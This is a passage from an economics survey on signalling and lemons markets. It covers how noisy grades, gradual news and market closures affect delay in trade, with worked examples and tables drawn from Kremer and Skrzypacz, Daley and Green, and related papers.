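Employers would lose money on any offer that a worker would accept, so they hire nobody. This is a market breakdown, because hiring any worker would spare her the rest of the wait without reducing her output.

Trade breaks down because the grade contains errors. A low type has a fair chance of being mistaken for a high type, so she expects to be paid more than she is worth and won't accept her true value. A high type expects to be paid less than she is worth but more than the average worker is worth. Employers therefore face a lemons problem, as in George Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars, where the owners of good cars won't sell at a price that reflects the average car.

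The length of the breakdown depends only on the cost of waiting and the quality of the grade, so more frequent offers don't shorten it. If the rest of the wait costs r, the two reservation prices are 1.58 − r and 1.42 − r. An employer can't hire everyone at 1.5 while r is below 0.08, because the higher reservation price is then above 1.5. If waiting costs 0.01 a week, the market is therefore effectively closed for the last eight weeks. With more than eight weeks to go, an employer could offer slightly less than 1.5, hire everyone and make a profit.

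Kremer and Skrzypacz prove that, with any finite number of types, trade stops before a noisy grade is announced, provided that the loss from delay is small enough for high types to wait. An offer that attracts one type also attracts every type below her. If it doesn't attract the highest type, the workers it does attract expect, on average, to be paid more than they are worth after the grade, so hiring them early also costs more than they are worth. If it attracts the highest type too, it must exceed the average value of all the remaining workers.

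They also work out a full equilibrium for an example in which the values are 5 and 10 and waiting costs 1, which is equivalent to values of 1 and 2 with a waiting cost of 0.2. Half of the workers are of each type, and the grade is right 95 per cent of the time. If the grade is due in a year, events run as follows.

1. At the start, employers offer 1. About 65 per cent of low types accept, which leaves a group in which 74 per cent are high types.
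2. During the first month, employers usually offer 1, but now and then one of them offers the average value of those still waiting, about 1.75. Everyone who gets the higher offer accepts it. The chance of getting it is just enough to compensate a low type for waiting, so low types are indifferent and leave gradually.
3. After about a month, 76 per cent of those left are high types. From then on, low types expect more than 1 from waiting and high types expect more than the average value of the group. Nobody is hired for the next eleven months.

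The share of high types at which hiring stops is

1 − √(q(1 − q)) / (2q − 1),

where q is the probability that the grade is right. This is the share at which a low type is indifferent between waiting and accepting 1, while a high type is indifferent between waiting and accepting the average. With q = 0.99 the share is 90 per cent, and hiring continues for about six and a half months.

The argument depends on everyone knowing when the grade will be announced. Kremer and Skrzypacz also expect trade to stop before each announcement if there are several, and before any period in which an announcement is very likely. If the grade is equally likely to arrive at any moment, there is no known date to wait for, and they report an equilibrium in which prices and the mix of sellers stay constant after the first period.

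### When the grade reveals everything

If the grade is always right, low types have nothing to gain from it. The worst worker still waiting would earn her value minus the cost of the remaining wait, so she is willing to sell at once for her value, which a buyer is willing to pay. Trade continues up to the last moment, but prices jump when the grade arrives.

Suppose the sellers who wait for the grade have values spread evenly between 10 and 20, so that once graded they sell for 15 on average. Just before the grade, a buyer who can't tell them apart would pay at most 15. Sellers worth more than 15 would refuse that price, because they can get their full value by waiting a moment. The offer would attract only sellers worth between 10 and 15, who are worth 12.5 on average, so the price can be at most 12.5.

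Kremer and Skrzypacz stop there because this is enough to prove that prices jump, but the argument can be repeated. At a price of 12.5, sellers worth more than that refuse, and the rest are worth 11.25 on average. In the end, only sellers worth barely more than 10 trade just before the grade, for about 10.

Average prices make this jump because better sellers trade after the grade. A seller worth 10 who waited would still get 10, so sellers have not overlooked an opportunity. A researcher who compared prices before and after announcements could mistake the difference for a reward for patience.

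With two types and a perfect grade, the earlier example changes in the same way. Three-quarters of low types leave at the start, and hiring continues all year. Just before the results, those hired earn 1.5 on average, because employers are equally likely to hire a low type at 1 or someone at close to 2. Everyone who waits for the results is a high type and earns 2.

### Pay that depends on the grade

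These results hold only if an early buyer cannot promise to adjust the price later. If he can, nobody has to wait. With the grade that is right 70 per cent of the time, an employer could hire everyone today and pay each worker 1.7 if the grade is good and 1.3 if it is bad. Workers would expect the same wages as before without having to wait, and the employer would break even.

Employers could even separate the types this way. Suppose a contract pays 2.75 after a good grade and 0.25 after a bad one. A high type expects

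0.7 × 2.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 2,

while a low type expects exactly 1, no more than she could get from a fixed wage. If workers don't mind risk, high types take this contract on the first day and low types take the fixed wage. Kremer and Skrzypacz conjecture that with such contracts all types would trade immediately, so any signalling would take place through the choice of contract. Product warranties work in a similar way, as do "collars" in finance, which adjust the terms of a deal within agreed limits.

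Such contracts may be impossible for several reasons. A student may have to leave school to take the job, and then she never gets a grade. A court may be unable to verify the grade, even if both sides can see it. The buyer may also be able to influence the grade. For example, someone who buys a company in the middle of a lawsuit can settle the case privately, and a new owner can delay sending documents to the drug regulator.

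The worker may also be unable to pay money back. If the grade were right only 60 per cent of the time, the separating contract would have to pay 4 after a good grade and −1 after a bad one, so a worker with a bad grade would owe her employer as much as a low type produces in a year. A less accurate grade requires a larger gap between the two payments, which workers are less likely to be able to afford.

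An owner who needs cash could instead borrow against the asset and sell it after the announcement. The model therefore applies best to sellers who cannot borrow cheaply.

### When waiting makes the worker more productive

So far, waiting has only been wasteful. Kremer and Skrzypacz also consider schooling that raises output, especially for high types, with a grade that reveals a worker's type perfectly. If it is efficient for high types to stay until the grade, both types get the efficient amount of schooling. High types receive the full return on their studies because the grade identifies them. Low types cannot gain by imitating them, so they leave when another day of school would no longer be worthwhile.

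If high types should ideally leave before the grade, some leave too early because early employers pay them the average output of a mixed group, which gives them only part of the return on further study. Others stay too long to get the grade. Low types never leave too early, but some stay too long in the hope of an offer meant for the average student.

### Grades when students can commit

Weiss's *A Sorting-cum-Learning Model of Education* (1983) gave grades a role in signalling long before these models of early offers. As Kremer and Skrzypacz describe his model, students commit to a length of education and employers cannot approach them until they graduate, which rules out early hiring. Weiss had already noticed that signalling can occur even if education costs every type the same.

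Students in Weiss's model also learn about themselves from their grades. This gives employers a reason to wait. In the earlier example with a demanding job and 60 per cent low types, a perfectly accurate grade would raise average output from 1.4 to 1.96, so it would be worth waiting for if the wait cost less than 0.56 per worker. A grade that was right 70 per cent of the time would raise it to only about 1.61.

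Who chooses to be graded also depends on how hard the test is. Bertola's *Equilibrium Self-Selection in Pass-Fail Tests* finds that making a difficult test harder can make less productive people more willing to take it, presumably because employers then count failure less heavily against them.

In *Market Signaling with Grades*, Daley and Green keep Spence's assumption that workers commit to their signals. After a worker chooses her signal, a noisy grade arrives, and employers use both. An accurate enough grade rules out the separating equilibria, as the section on countersignalling explained. With two types, if low types are rare, nobody signals and everyone relies on the grade. If low types are common, all high types send a moderate signal and some low types send it too.

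Education costs here are the same as in the original two-type example, and the grade is right 80 per cent of the time. If more than about a quarter of workers are low types, high types acquire 0.53 units of education, rather than the one unit they acquire in the Riley outcome. Enough low types also enrol to make up a quarter of the students. A low-type student expects a wage of 1.53 and has 1 left after education costs, the same as if she had not enrolled. A high type expects 1.83 and has 1.56 left, compared with 1.5 in the Riley outcome. When half of the workers are low types, the surplus lost per worker falls from 0.25 in the Riley outcome to 0.22. The grade lets high types acquire less education, but the education costs of the low types who enrol offset most of that saving.

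If fewer than a quarter of workers are low types, nobody gets any education. With 1 per cent low types, a high type earns 1.99 rather than the 1.5 that made Stiglitz doubt the standard refinements. Daley and Green prove that the outcome always approaches the full-information one as one type becomes very rare. In the example, however, high types' payoff still jumps from 1.56 to 1.83 when the share of low types falls below a quarter and high types stop signalling. This is easier to accept than a jump when the last low type disappears, but it still arises because D1 restricts what employers may believe.

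### A grade that creates signalling

The grade reduces education in this example because high types were already signalling. Other signals, such as money spent on advertising or an offer to work for less at first, might cost both types the same. In that case nobody signals without a grade, and introducing one can lead to wasteful signalling. *Informative tests in signaling environments* (Weksler and Zik, 2022) studies this version of Daley and Green's model.

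Suppose 60 per cent of workers are low types and the grade is right 70 per cent of the time. In the only equilibrium that survives D1, every high type and two-thirds of low types spend 0.42 on the signal. High types are left with 1.16 and low types with 1. Without the grade, every worker would earn 1.4, so the grade makes everyone worse off. Even with the grade, both types would do better if nobody signalled, since high types would expect to earn 1.49 and low types 1.34.

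Workers signal anyway because employers draw conclusions from a slightly larger expense. As long as most people in a group are low types, looking a little better before the grade helps a high type more than a low type, because her grade is more likely to confirm that impression. Under D1, employers therefore attribute any small extra expense to a high type, so pooling without signals cannot be an equilibrium. This advantage peaks once half the group are high types, and spending goes no further. The same reservations apply as in Stiglitz's original critique. If employers drew no conclusion from an unexpected expense, the pool would survive and the grade would do no harm.

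More accurate grades don't necessarily reduce the waste. Weksler and Zik show that the amount of signalling depends on whether bad grades are more informative than good ones. A test that every high type and nine out of ten low types pass is almost useless by itself, but it leads to full separation. High types spend 0.9 on the signal and are left with 1.1. Low types stay out, because a low type who imitated them would expect a wage of 1.9 and have only 1 left. A test that low types never pass, but that some high types fail, leads to no signalling at all.

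Weksler and Zik suggest that this may explain part of the appeal of grade inflation. When nearly every student gets an A or a B, a lower mark is strong evidence against the few who receive one, and employers may learn more from students' signals than they would under a stricter scale. This would benefit employers but leave students worse off.

### Who pays for the wait

In Kremer and Skrzypacz's basic model, early hiring wastes nothing, so total surplus is highest with no grade. The following table shows the outcomes when values are 1 and 2, the two types are equally common, and waiting a year for the grade costs a worker of either type 0.2. Without a grade, everyone earns 1.5.

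| Grade is right | Who is hired before the grade | Low type | High type | Surplus lost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | Everyone, at once | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 85% | Nobody | 1.06 | 1.55 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 36%, all in the first month | 1 | 1.74 | 0.13 |
| 99% | 51%, all in the first six and a half months | 1 | 1.79 | 0.11 |
| Always | 60%, throughout the year | 1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |

(The first row assumes that employers draw no conclusion from a refusal.)

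A very inaccurate grade does no harm here because it isn't worth waiting for. The loss is greatest when the grade is accurate enough to make high types wait but inaccurate enough to give low types hope. Everyone then waits, and high types gain about 0.05 each while low types lose about 0.45. If the grade is more accurate than this, more low types give up early, which reduces the total loss from waiting. High types gain in every row but the first, so they would vote for the grade. Because their gains offset part of low types' losses, low types lose more than the net loss.

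The loss also depends on when the grade is announced, and is largest at the latest date for which high types are still willing to wait. If waiting costs 0.2 a year and the grade is right 85 per cent of the time, announcing it after six months instead of twelve would halve the loss. Delaying it to fifteen months would raise the cost of waiting to 0.25, slightly more than the 0.245 that a high type expects to gain from the grade, and employers could again hire everyone at once.

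All this assumes that, without the grade, everyone would trade at the average price. Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Costs and Benefits of Dynamic Trading in a Lemons Market*, study owners who would not. In their main example, an asset is worth c to its owner and (1 + c)/2 to buyers, with c spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the owners of the best assets have little reason to sell at an average price. On a known date everyone learns c, and all remaining owners sell. Let δ be the value today of one unit of money paid on that date. If the market is always open, the expected gain from trade is

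(2 + δ³) / 12,

compared with 3/12 if everyone could sell at once. An earlier announcement always helps, because without one the best owners would have to hold on to their assets for a long time to prove their quality.

If owners can sell only at the start or after the announcement, a distant announcement slightly reduces the gain from trade. The gain falls from 0.222 with no announcement to 0.219 when δ is one half, because some owners who would have sold at the start wait instead. The announcement raises the gain only if δ is more than three-quarters. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the announcement would have to come within about three years.

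### Closing the market before the news

A regulator could try to limit the wait by closing the market temporarily. In Fuchs and Skrzypacz's example, fewer chances to trade are better. If the asset's quality will never become public, a market that is always open loses three times as much, compared with immediate trade, as one that opens only once. Owners have little reason to accept a low price if they can try again tomorrow. A short closure immediately after the first offers raises the gains from trade in a much wider range of cases, because about twice as many types sell at the start as would otherwise have sold by the end of the closure.

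Closing the market just before the news, which happens more often in practice, does much less good. Suppose the news is due after ten years, the interest rate is 10 per cent and the market closes for the last year. Many owners then sell at the last opportunity, at a price that reflects the average quality of this group. Owners who might have sold a little earlier wait for this better price, so trade stops after about 8.2 years and resumes only at that last opportunity. The closure causes this pause, whereas in Kremer and Skrzypacz's model a noisy grade causes one while the market is open. The delay cancels most of the benefit in this example, and with some other distributions of quality the closure reduces the gain from trade.

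In the published version, Fuchs and Skrzypacz (2019) argue for closing markets only when the sellers are present from the start. If sellers arrive at random times, keeping the market open continuously is best.

### What happens when schools hide grades

Some schools stop employers from seeing students' grades. If grades mainly replace other signals, students at these schools should put more effort into those other signals. In Kellogg Insight's *The Surprising Importance of Grades*, Green argued that hiding grades at business schools makes students spend more on signalling and leaves them worse off.

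The evidence partly supports him. Floyd, Lee and Tomar (2022), in *Making the Grade (But Not Disclosing It)*, find that students whose grades are withheld take part in more extracurricular activities and enrol in harder courses. They also spend less time with their first employer after graduation, as one would expect if employers had made poorer matches. The harder courses are difficult to interpret. Students may take them to impress employers or because a low mark no longer harms them, and what they learn is not wasted. The finding on extracurricular activities is closer to a test of the theory, since hiding grades does not make those activities less risky.

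## Waiting for news that arrives gradually

In Kremer and Skrzypacz's model, the grade arrives on a date everyone knows, and hiring stops as that date approaches. But buyers often learn about quality gradually. Employers learn about a student from each piece of coursework, and buyers learn about a young company from each month's sales. Daley and Green (2012), in *Waiting for News in the Market for Lemons*, study a seller who can trade at any moment while public news about her accumulates. Trade can still stop, but whether it does depends on what buyers currently think of her rather than on the date.

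### Two chances to sell

An early version of the paper, Daley and Green (2009), *Waiting for News in the Dynamic Market for Lemons*, begins with an entrepreneur who knows whether her start-up is a hit or a letdown. In each period a hit earns 1 with probability ¾, and a letdown earns 1 with probability ¼. Buyers discount the future at 10 per cent a period, while the entrepreneur, who is short of cash, discounts it at 25 per cent. A hit is therefore worth 7.5 to buyers and 3 to her, and a letdown is worth 2.5 to buyers and 1 to her. She can sell now or one period later, after everyone has seen the first period's earnings. Competing buyers make her secret offers.

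Let p be the market belief, the probability that buyers assign to a hit. The company is worth 2.5 + 5p to them on average. At the last chance to sell, the owner of a hit accepts any price of at least 3, so both types sell if p is 10 per cent or more. Below that, only letdowns sell, for 2.5.

At the first chance, each type compares the price today with what she expects from waiting.

- Suppose p is 54.8 per cent, so that buyers would pay 5.24 today. If the owner of a hit waits, she earns 1 with probability ¾, and the belief then rises to 78 per cent and the price to 6.42. Otherwise the belief falls to 29 per cent and the price to 3.94. Waiting is worth (¾ × 7.42 + ¼ × 3.94) / 1.25 = 5.24, so she is indifferent. At higher beliefs she sells, and at lower ones she waits.
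- Suppose p is 12.5 per cent. The owner of a letdown has a ¼ chance of earning 1 and then selling for 4, and otherwise sells for 2.5. Waiting is worth (¼ × 5 + ¾ × 2.5) / 1.25 = 2.5, exactly what buyers would pay for a known letdown today. At higher beliefs she prefers to wait.

Between these two beliefs nobody sells at the first chance, though everyone would if it were the only chance. Because they can sell later, the owner of a hit holds out for a better price, and the owner of a letdown waits in the hope of a lucky period.

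### What moves the market belief

In the full model, new buyers make secret offers at every moment, as in Swinkels's model. The news is a running score,

X(t) = μt + σB(t),

where B(t) is random noise (a Brownian motion) and the drift μ is higher for the high type than for the low type. The quality of the news depends only on the gap between the two drifts divided by σ, which is written s below. If s is 1 and time is in years, the types' expected scores differ after one year by one standard deviation of the noise. Someone who had to guess a seller's type from that year's score alone would be right 69 per cent of the time.

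Buyers also learn from the fact that the seller is still there. Daley and Green (2018), in *Bargaining and News*, separate the two sources of information. In terms of odds, p/(1 − p), their rule is

odds now = odds at the start × (likelihood of the news from a high type / likelihood from a low type) × (share of high types still unsold / share of low types still unsold).

For example, suppose high and low types were equally likely at the start, and the news so far is twice as likely to come from a high type. Suppose also that a third of low types would have sold by now, but no high types. The odds that a remaining seller is a high type are then 1 × 2 × 1/(2/3) = 3, so the market belief is 75 per cent. The news alone would have raised it only to 67 per cent.

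### Three regions

For example, suppose again that workers produce either 1 or 2. A student earns nothing until she takes a job, everyone discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, and s is 1. Waiting therefore only delays her wage. Daley and Green's equations then give cut-offs of a = 27.5 per cent and b = 81 per cent.

- If p is at least b, employers hire everyone immediately at the average value, 1 + p.
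- If p is between a and b, employers hire nobody, and both sides wait for news.
- If p is below a, employers offer 1. High types refuse, and low types accept with probability (a − p) / (a(1 − p)).

When employers think a worker is equally likely to be a high or low type, a high type expects 1.62 from waiting and a low type expects 1.07. The two types are worth only 1.5 on average, and a low type is worth 1, so employers face the same lemons problem that stops hiring before a final grade. Here, however, good or bad news can end the problem at any time.

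In the lowest region, suppose that 20 of 100 students are high types. Low types accept the offer of 1 with probability 34 per cent, so about 27 of the 80 leave. The 20 high types then make up 27.5 per cent of the 73 who remain, which raises the belief to a. As in Dilmé and Li's model, low types cannot all leave at once, because any who stayed would then earn much more. If none left, the belief would stay low, and waiting would be worth less than 1 to them. Once the belief is at a, further bad news makes just enough low types leave to offset it. The belief about the remaining students therefore never stays below a, however bad their results.

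The cut-offs come from the value of waiting. Let F(H) and F(L) be what the two types expect, as functions of the logarithm of the odds, and let K(H) and K(L) be what each would get from never selling, which is zero for the students. With r as the discount rate, these values satisfy the following equations while nobody trades:

r F(H) = r K(H) + (s²/2) × (F″(H) + F′(H))

r F(L) = r K(L) + (s²/2) × (F″(L) − F′(L)).

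The slope F′ enters with opposite signs because a high type expects the news to raise the belief and a low type expects the news to lower it. At b, both types receive the average value. The high type must also be indifferent to waiting a moment longer, so F(H) must have the same slope at b as the average value. At a, the low type expects to receive what she is worth, and both curves are flat because the belief goes no lower. These six conditions determine a and b, provided that high types don't want to wait at beliefs above b.

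### Two students with the same results

News arrives continuously in the model, but quarterly results are easier to follow. With s = 1, a high type has a 62.5 per cent chance of a good quarter and a low type has a 37.5 per cent chance, so a good quarter multiplies the odds that the type is high by 5/3 and a bad quarter divides them by 5/3.

Take one student of each type, both of whom start at a belief of 50 per cent and have three bad quarters.

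1. The first bad quarter lowers the belief to 37.5 per cent. Employers make no serious offer.
2. The second lowers it to 26.5 per cent, just below a. Employers offer 1, and a low type accepts with a probability of 5 per cent. Both students refuse, which returns the belief to 27.5 per cent.
3. The third bad quarter would leave the belief at 18.6 per cent. A low type now accepts with a probability of 40 per cent, and this one does. She earns 1, and employers know her type.
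4. The high type refuses again, so the belief about her returns to 27.5 per cent. She then has five good quarters. The belief rises to 39, 51, 64, 75 and finally 83 per cent, and an employer hires her for 1.83.

At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a wage of 1.83 after two years is worth about 1.66 at the start, more than the 1.5 she would have earned if employers had hired everyone immediately. Her refusals helped her, because without them the three bad quarters would have left the belief at 17.8 per cent, and five good quarters would have raised it only to 73.5 per cent.

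A low type who keeps refusing may also be lucky. High types always reach b eventually, and from a belief of p a low type reaches it with probability

p(1 − b) / (b(1 − p)).

Starting from 50 per cent, 24 per cent of low types end up with the high wage, and the rest sell for 1.

### Job markets and markets for lemons

Spence's students and Akerlof's car owners differ in what they get if they never trade. The owner of a good car can keep driving it, so she would rather keep it than sell at the price of a bad one. An able student would rather accept a low type's wage than never work. Daley and Green say the static lemons condition holds in the car owner's case, meaning that K(H), what the high type gets from never selling, is greater than the value of a low type to buyers.

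If sellers can trade only once, this condition determines whether the market fails. If they have repeated chances to trade and the news is informative enough, both markets have the same three regions. The able student has no use for her own labour, but she has a reservation price because she may get a better offer later. In the example, she expects at least 1.56 however low the belief falls, so she refuses a wage of 1, just as the car owner refuses the price of a bad car.

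If a good car is worth 1.25 to its owner and a bad one nothing, and the rest of the example is unchanged, the cut-offs rise to 54 and 94 per cent because the owner can use the good car while she waits. So the two markets have different equilibria. The 2009 version claimed that they have "the same unique equilibrium", but the abstract of the published article claims only that they have the same equilibrium structure.

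Uniqueness also requires that strategies depend only on the current belief, and that buyers not think less of a seller merely because she unexpectedly refuses an offer. The second restriction plays the same role as divine equilibrium in Kremer and Skrzypacz's model. For the job market, the 2009 version adds a third restriction, that a rise in the belief never lowers a seller's payoff, because otherwise a seller could gain by sabotaging her own news.

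The two markets differ more when news is weak. If s is 0.5 instead of 1, no student gains enough from waiting for news to justify delaying her wage, so employers hire everyone immediately at the average value, as in Swinkels's model without news. In the car market, the owner of a good car will not sell for less than 1.25, so both types can sell immediately only if p is at least 25 per cent. If p is lower and news is uninformative, some low types sell for 1 until good cars make up 25 per cent of those left. Buyers then offer 1.25 after a random delay, just long enough to make low types indifferent between selling for 1 and waiting. Each type's payoff is the same as in Akerlof's market.

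### Does better news help?

The following table applies the model to students who start at a belief of 50 per cent. If employers hired everyone at once, each student would earn 1.5.

| Quality of news, s | Beliefs at which nobody is hired | Low type expects | High type expects | Surplus lost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 23% to 65% | 1.22 | 1.52 | 0.13 |
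| 1 | 28% to 81% | 1.07 | 1.62 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 32% to 95% | 1.01 | 1.83 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 33% to 99% | 1.00 | 1.94 | 0.03 |

As with a grade on a known date, the loss is greatest when the information is of intermediate quality. The loss depends on r and s only through r/s², so making everyone more patient affects it in the same way as improving the news.

The effect of better news also depends on employers' initial belief. At a belief of 20 per cent, raising s from 1 to 2 reduces the loss from 0.09 to 0.04. At 90 per cent, it raises the loss from zero to 0.04, because high types whom employers would have hired immediately at 1.9 now hold out for more. Daley and Green prove that, whenever the static lemons condition holds, better news reduces the loss when buyers are pessimistic and increases it at higher beliefs, up to the point where everyone trades at once. Under the same condition, better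 news never lowers the high type's payoff or raises the low type's.

In the job market, surplus is highest with no news, just as it was with no grade. In the car market, news can raise it. If buyers believe a car has a 20 per cent chance of being good and there is no news, the owner of a good car gets no more than the 1.25 it is worth to her, and the market loses 0.15 per car. With news at s = 1, the loss falls to 0.03, because owners of good cars eventually sell at a high price. But if buyers start with a belief of 50 per cent, trade is immediate without news, and the same news creates a loss of 0.08. In Daley and Green's calculations, the average loss over all starting beliefs first rises and then falls as news improves.

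### Stronger bad news

Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, finds another way better information can reduce surplus. A seller visits several buyers one at a time in random order and sells to the first who accepts a fixed price. Each buyer sees only her private signal and does not know how many others have refused. The asset is worth more than the price if its quality is high and less if it is low, so selling a low-quality asset destroys surplus. In Daley and Green's model, by contrast, every trade creates surplus and the only loss comes from delay.

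Suppose the asset is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, the seller values it at 0.5 and charges that price, and there are five buyers. Each buyer's signal is good for 30 per cent of high-quality assets and 10 per cent of low-quality ones. Buyers accept after a good signal. The seller eventually finds a buyer for 83 per cent of high-quality assets and 41 per cent of low-quality ones, for a surplus of

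½ × 0.83 × 0.5 − ½ × 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.106.

Now let the signal be good for 60 per cent of high-quality assets and 20 per cent of low-quality ones. A good signal is still three times as likely for a high-quality asset, so it is as convincing as before, but a bad signal is stronger evidence of low quality. Every buyer is therefore better informed, yet surplus falls to 0.079. Sales of high-quality assets rise by 16 percentage points, to 99 per cent, while sales of low-quality assets rise by 26 points, to 67 per cent. Most of the high-quality assets would have sold anyway, whereas each of the five buyers is now more likely to get a misleading good signal about a low-quality asset. A buyer with a good signal would refuse if she knew that the four others had seen bad ones, but she doesn't know what they saw.

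Akkar proves that with signals of this kind, strengthening bad news eventually reduces surplus, while strengthening good news always increases it. If the signal were good for 22 per cent of high-quality assets and never for low-quality ones, a bad signal would be as informative as in the first case and surplus would be 0.179. Adding buyers can also reduce surplus. With the original signals, it falls to 0.03 when there are twenty buyers instead of five, because almost every low-quality asset eventually finds a buyer.

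Akkar applies this to lending. European Central Bank guidelines tell banks to be stricter about letting staff raise a borrower's computer-generated credit score than about letting them lower it. The usual reason is distrust of the bank's judgement, but in Akkar's model the rule would make sense even if that judgement were sound, because other lenders may already have turned down a borrower with a poor score.

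Private signals can matter even when every trade creates surplus. In *Trading Dynamics in the Market for Lemons*, Kaya and Kim (2013) study a seller who meets buyers at random times, each of whom has a private, noisy signal of the asset's quality. Buyers' beliefs about quality gradually rise or fall, depending on where they start, and making the asset more transparent can raise or lower efficiency.

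### One buyer instead of many

The three regions remain an equilibrium if offers are public, if the seller can sell the asset in parts, or if only one new buyer arrives at each moment. *Supplement to "Waiting for News in the Market for Lemons"* (Daley and Green, 2012) shows that they also appear when time is divided into short periods and the news is a series of small steps up or down. The assumption of two types is harder to relax, because with three types buyers' beliefs are no longer a single number, so two cut-offs cannot describe when trade stops.

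The result changes if a single buyer stays throughout and can keep revising her offer. Daley and Green give the example of a start-up that has tailored its product to one large firm. The firm uses the news to wait until it is confident that quality is high. Meanwhile, it would like to offer low types less than they are worth, but it cannot keep its offers that low, because each refusal improves its opinion of the seller and tempts it to offer more. A low type foresees this and demands a higher price now.

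In the car example, a single buyer pays 1.25 once the belief reaches 80 per cent, whereas competing buyers and sellers wait until 94 per cent. Below 80 per cent, she makes offers that only low types accept and that exceed what a low type is worth to her. At a belief of 50 per cent, for example, she offers about 1.06 for a car worth 1. She loses money if the seller accepts, but a refusal raises her estimate of the car. The gain and the loss cancel exactly, so she does no better than if the price were fixed at 1.25 and she could only choose when to buy.

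In the job market, a single employer hires everyone at once, however informative the news would be. She pays the lowest wage that a high type would accept rather than never work. Even low types are worth more than this wage, so she gains nothing by waiting to identify them. Competition therefore causes the delay in the earlier example, because the prospect of rival offers near 2 makes a high type hold out. But removing competition would hardly help students, since a student with no alternative would earn almost nothing and the employer would keep nearly all the surplus.

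### When the buyer may have to sell again

Buyers of shares and bonds often expect to resell them. *An Information-Based Theory of Time-Varying Liquidity* (Daley and Green, 2016) assumes that any owner may suddenly need cash. A buyer therefore pays less today, because she may want to sell when trading has stopped. The lower price makes owners of good assets less willing to sell, which makes trading more likely to stop.

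With parameters chosen to resemble corporate debt and asset-backed securities, trade stops when buyers think there is a 5 to 10 per cent chance that an asset is bad. Owners of bad assets may start to sell at low prices once the market puts the chance of default at 20 to 30 per cent. In normal times, the risk of a breakdown lowers prices by 2 to 5 per cent. At the worst point, delay destroys 6 to 8 per cent of total surplus. These figures are calculated from the model, not estimated from market data.

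If several people own shares in the same asset and one sells at a low price, buyers learn that the asset is bad, and the other owners sell too. In the model, this apparent panic improves efficiency because it ends the uncertainty that had stopped trade.

### Evidence on delay

Adelino, Gerardi and Hartman-Glaser (2019), in *Are lemons sold first?*, looked for signalling through delay in American home loans. Among mortgages that lenders sold to private investors, those that took longer to sell performed better. Investors also paid higher prices, and so accepted lower yields, for pools of older loans. Both effects were strongest for "Alt-A" loans, which rank between prime and subprime.

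This is what we would expect if lenders with good loans were willing to wait, but it doesn't separate the two sources of information in Daley and Green's model. A loan still unsold after six months also has a six-month repayment record, and investors may be paying more because of that record as well as because the lender waited.

Ding and Lehrer (2025), in *Waiting for the Right Offer*, tested the single-buyer model in the laboratory. The seller knew whether her good was worth 300 or 60 to the buyer, and goods worth 60 were twice as common. Selling a good worth 300 cost her 180, while selling one worth 60 cost her nothing, so the static lemons condition held. After each refusal, the game had a 4 per cent chance of ending without a deal. In two of the three treatments, buyers watched a line that moved up or down each round. In one of these, the line moved up 55 per cent of the time for goods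 worth 300 and 45 per cent of the time for goods worth 60.

The next table shows averages over all twelve games, from the *Online Appendix for Waiting for the Right Offer*. Rounds are counted only for sales that went through, and payoffs are in points.

| | No news | News, first treatment | News, second treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 42 | 37 | 43 |
| Round of sale, high type | 12.8 | 16.5 | 16.2 |
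| Round of sale, low type | 7.9 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| Buyer's payoff | −12 | 10 | 17 |
| Low type's payoff | 98 | 61 | 61 |

News mainly moved money from low-type sellers to buyers, who often overpaid for the less valuable good when there was no news. It did not raise efficiency. In the model, a buyer who is not yet ready to pay 180 always offers more than 60, so that she can learn from refusals. But with news, only 6 or 7 per cent of actual offers fell between these two prices, and the average first offer was below 30.

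Buyers also reacted too little to the news. In the first news treatment, the theory predicts that two upward moves in a row should raise the next offer by about 30 points more than two downward moves, but the actual difference was 11. Ding and Lehrer find that buyers made sizeable changes only after enough good signals had accumulated. Sellers responded less to the news and seemed to wait for an acceptable price.

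## Private monitoring: a politician who cannot see how she is judged

In Daley and Green's model, a seller always knows what buyers think of her because she sees the same news as they do. But an employee may not know what her manager has noticed, and a politician may not know what a journalist has heard about her. Cisternas and Kolb (2025), in *Signalling with Private Monitoring*, study a sender who never sees the evidence that her actions produce. She has to estimate what the receiver believes from her memory of her own past actions, which differ by type.

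Game theorists call this private monitoring. Applicants in the countersignalling models cannot see their references either, but they cannot infer anything about the contents from their own past choices.

### A politician with a bias to hide

In *Signaling with Private Monitoring*, a working-paper version of the article, Cisternas and Kolb (2021) apply the model to a politician's reputation. Her type, θ, is her bias on some issue. Zero means she has no bias, and positive and negative values represent opposite leanings. She knows θ, but everyone else knows only that it is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance γ°.

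Between date 0 and date T the politician acts continuously. Her action a at each moment might be a vote, a favour or a statement to a lobby group. A news outlet has private sources who tell it, with errors, what she has done. Its evidence Y grows according to

dY = a dt + σ_Y dB,

where B is random noise of the kind that Daley and Green used and σ_Y is its strength. The politician does not see Y. The outlet always reports its best estimate of her bias, M̂, but the reporting is imprecise too, so she and the public see only M̂ plus noise of strength σ_X. If σ_X is zero, she knows her reputation exactly. If it is infinite, she gets no feedback at all.

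Leaving out discounting, her payoff is

−∫ (a − θ)² dt − ψM̂(T)².

The first term is her loss from acting against her own convictions. The second is her loss from looking biased at the end, when she might be up for reappointment, and ψ is the weight she gives it.

Spence's able workers want employers to know their type, but this politician wants to hide hers. Spence's basic example has two types and a wage that rises in step with the employer's estimate. The politician's bias can take any value, and her loss quadruples when she is thought to be twice as biased. The evidence about her type is also noisy, so the outlet never learns it for certain. Separation is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how much more extreme the actions of more biased politicians are. A form of single crossing still holds, because a more biased politician loses less by taking a slightly more extreme action.

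The squared loss gives her a reason to care what the outlet thinks of her now. Lowering her final reputation from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces her loss by 0.17ψ, but lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces her loss by only 0.03ψ. If the loss were linear, each reduction of 0.1 would help her equally, and she could ignore her current reputation.

### Beliefs about beliefs

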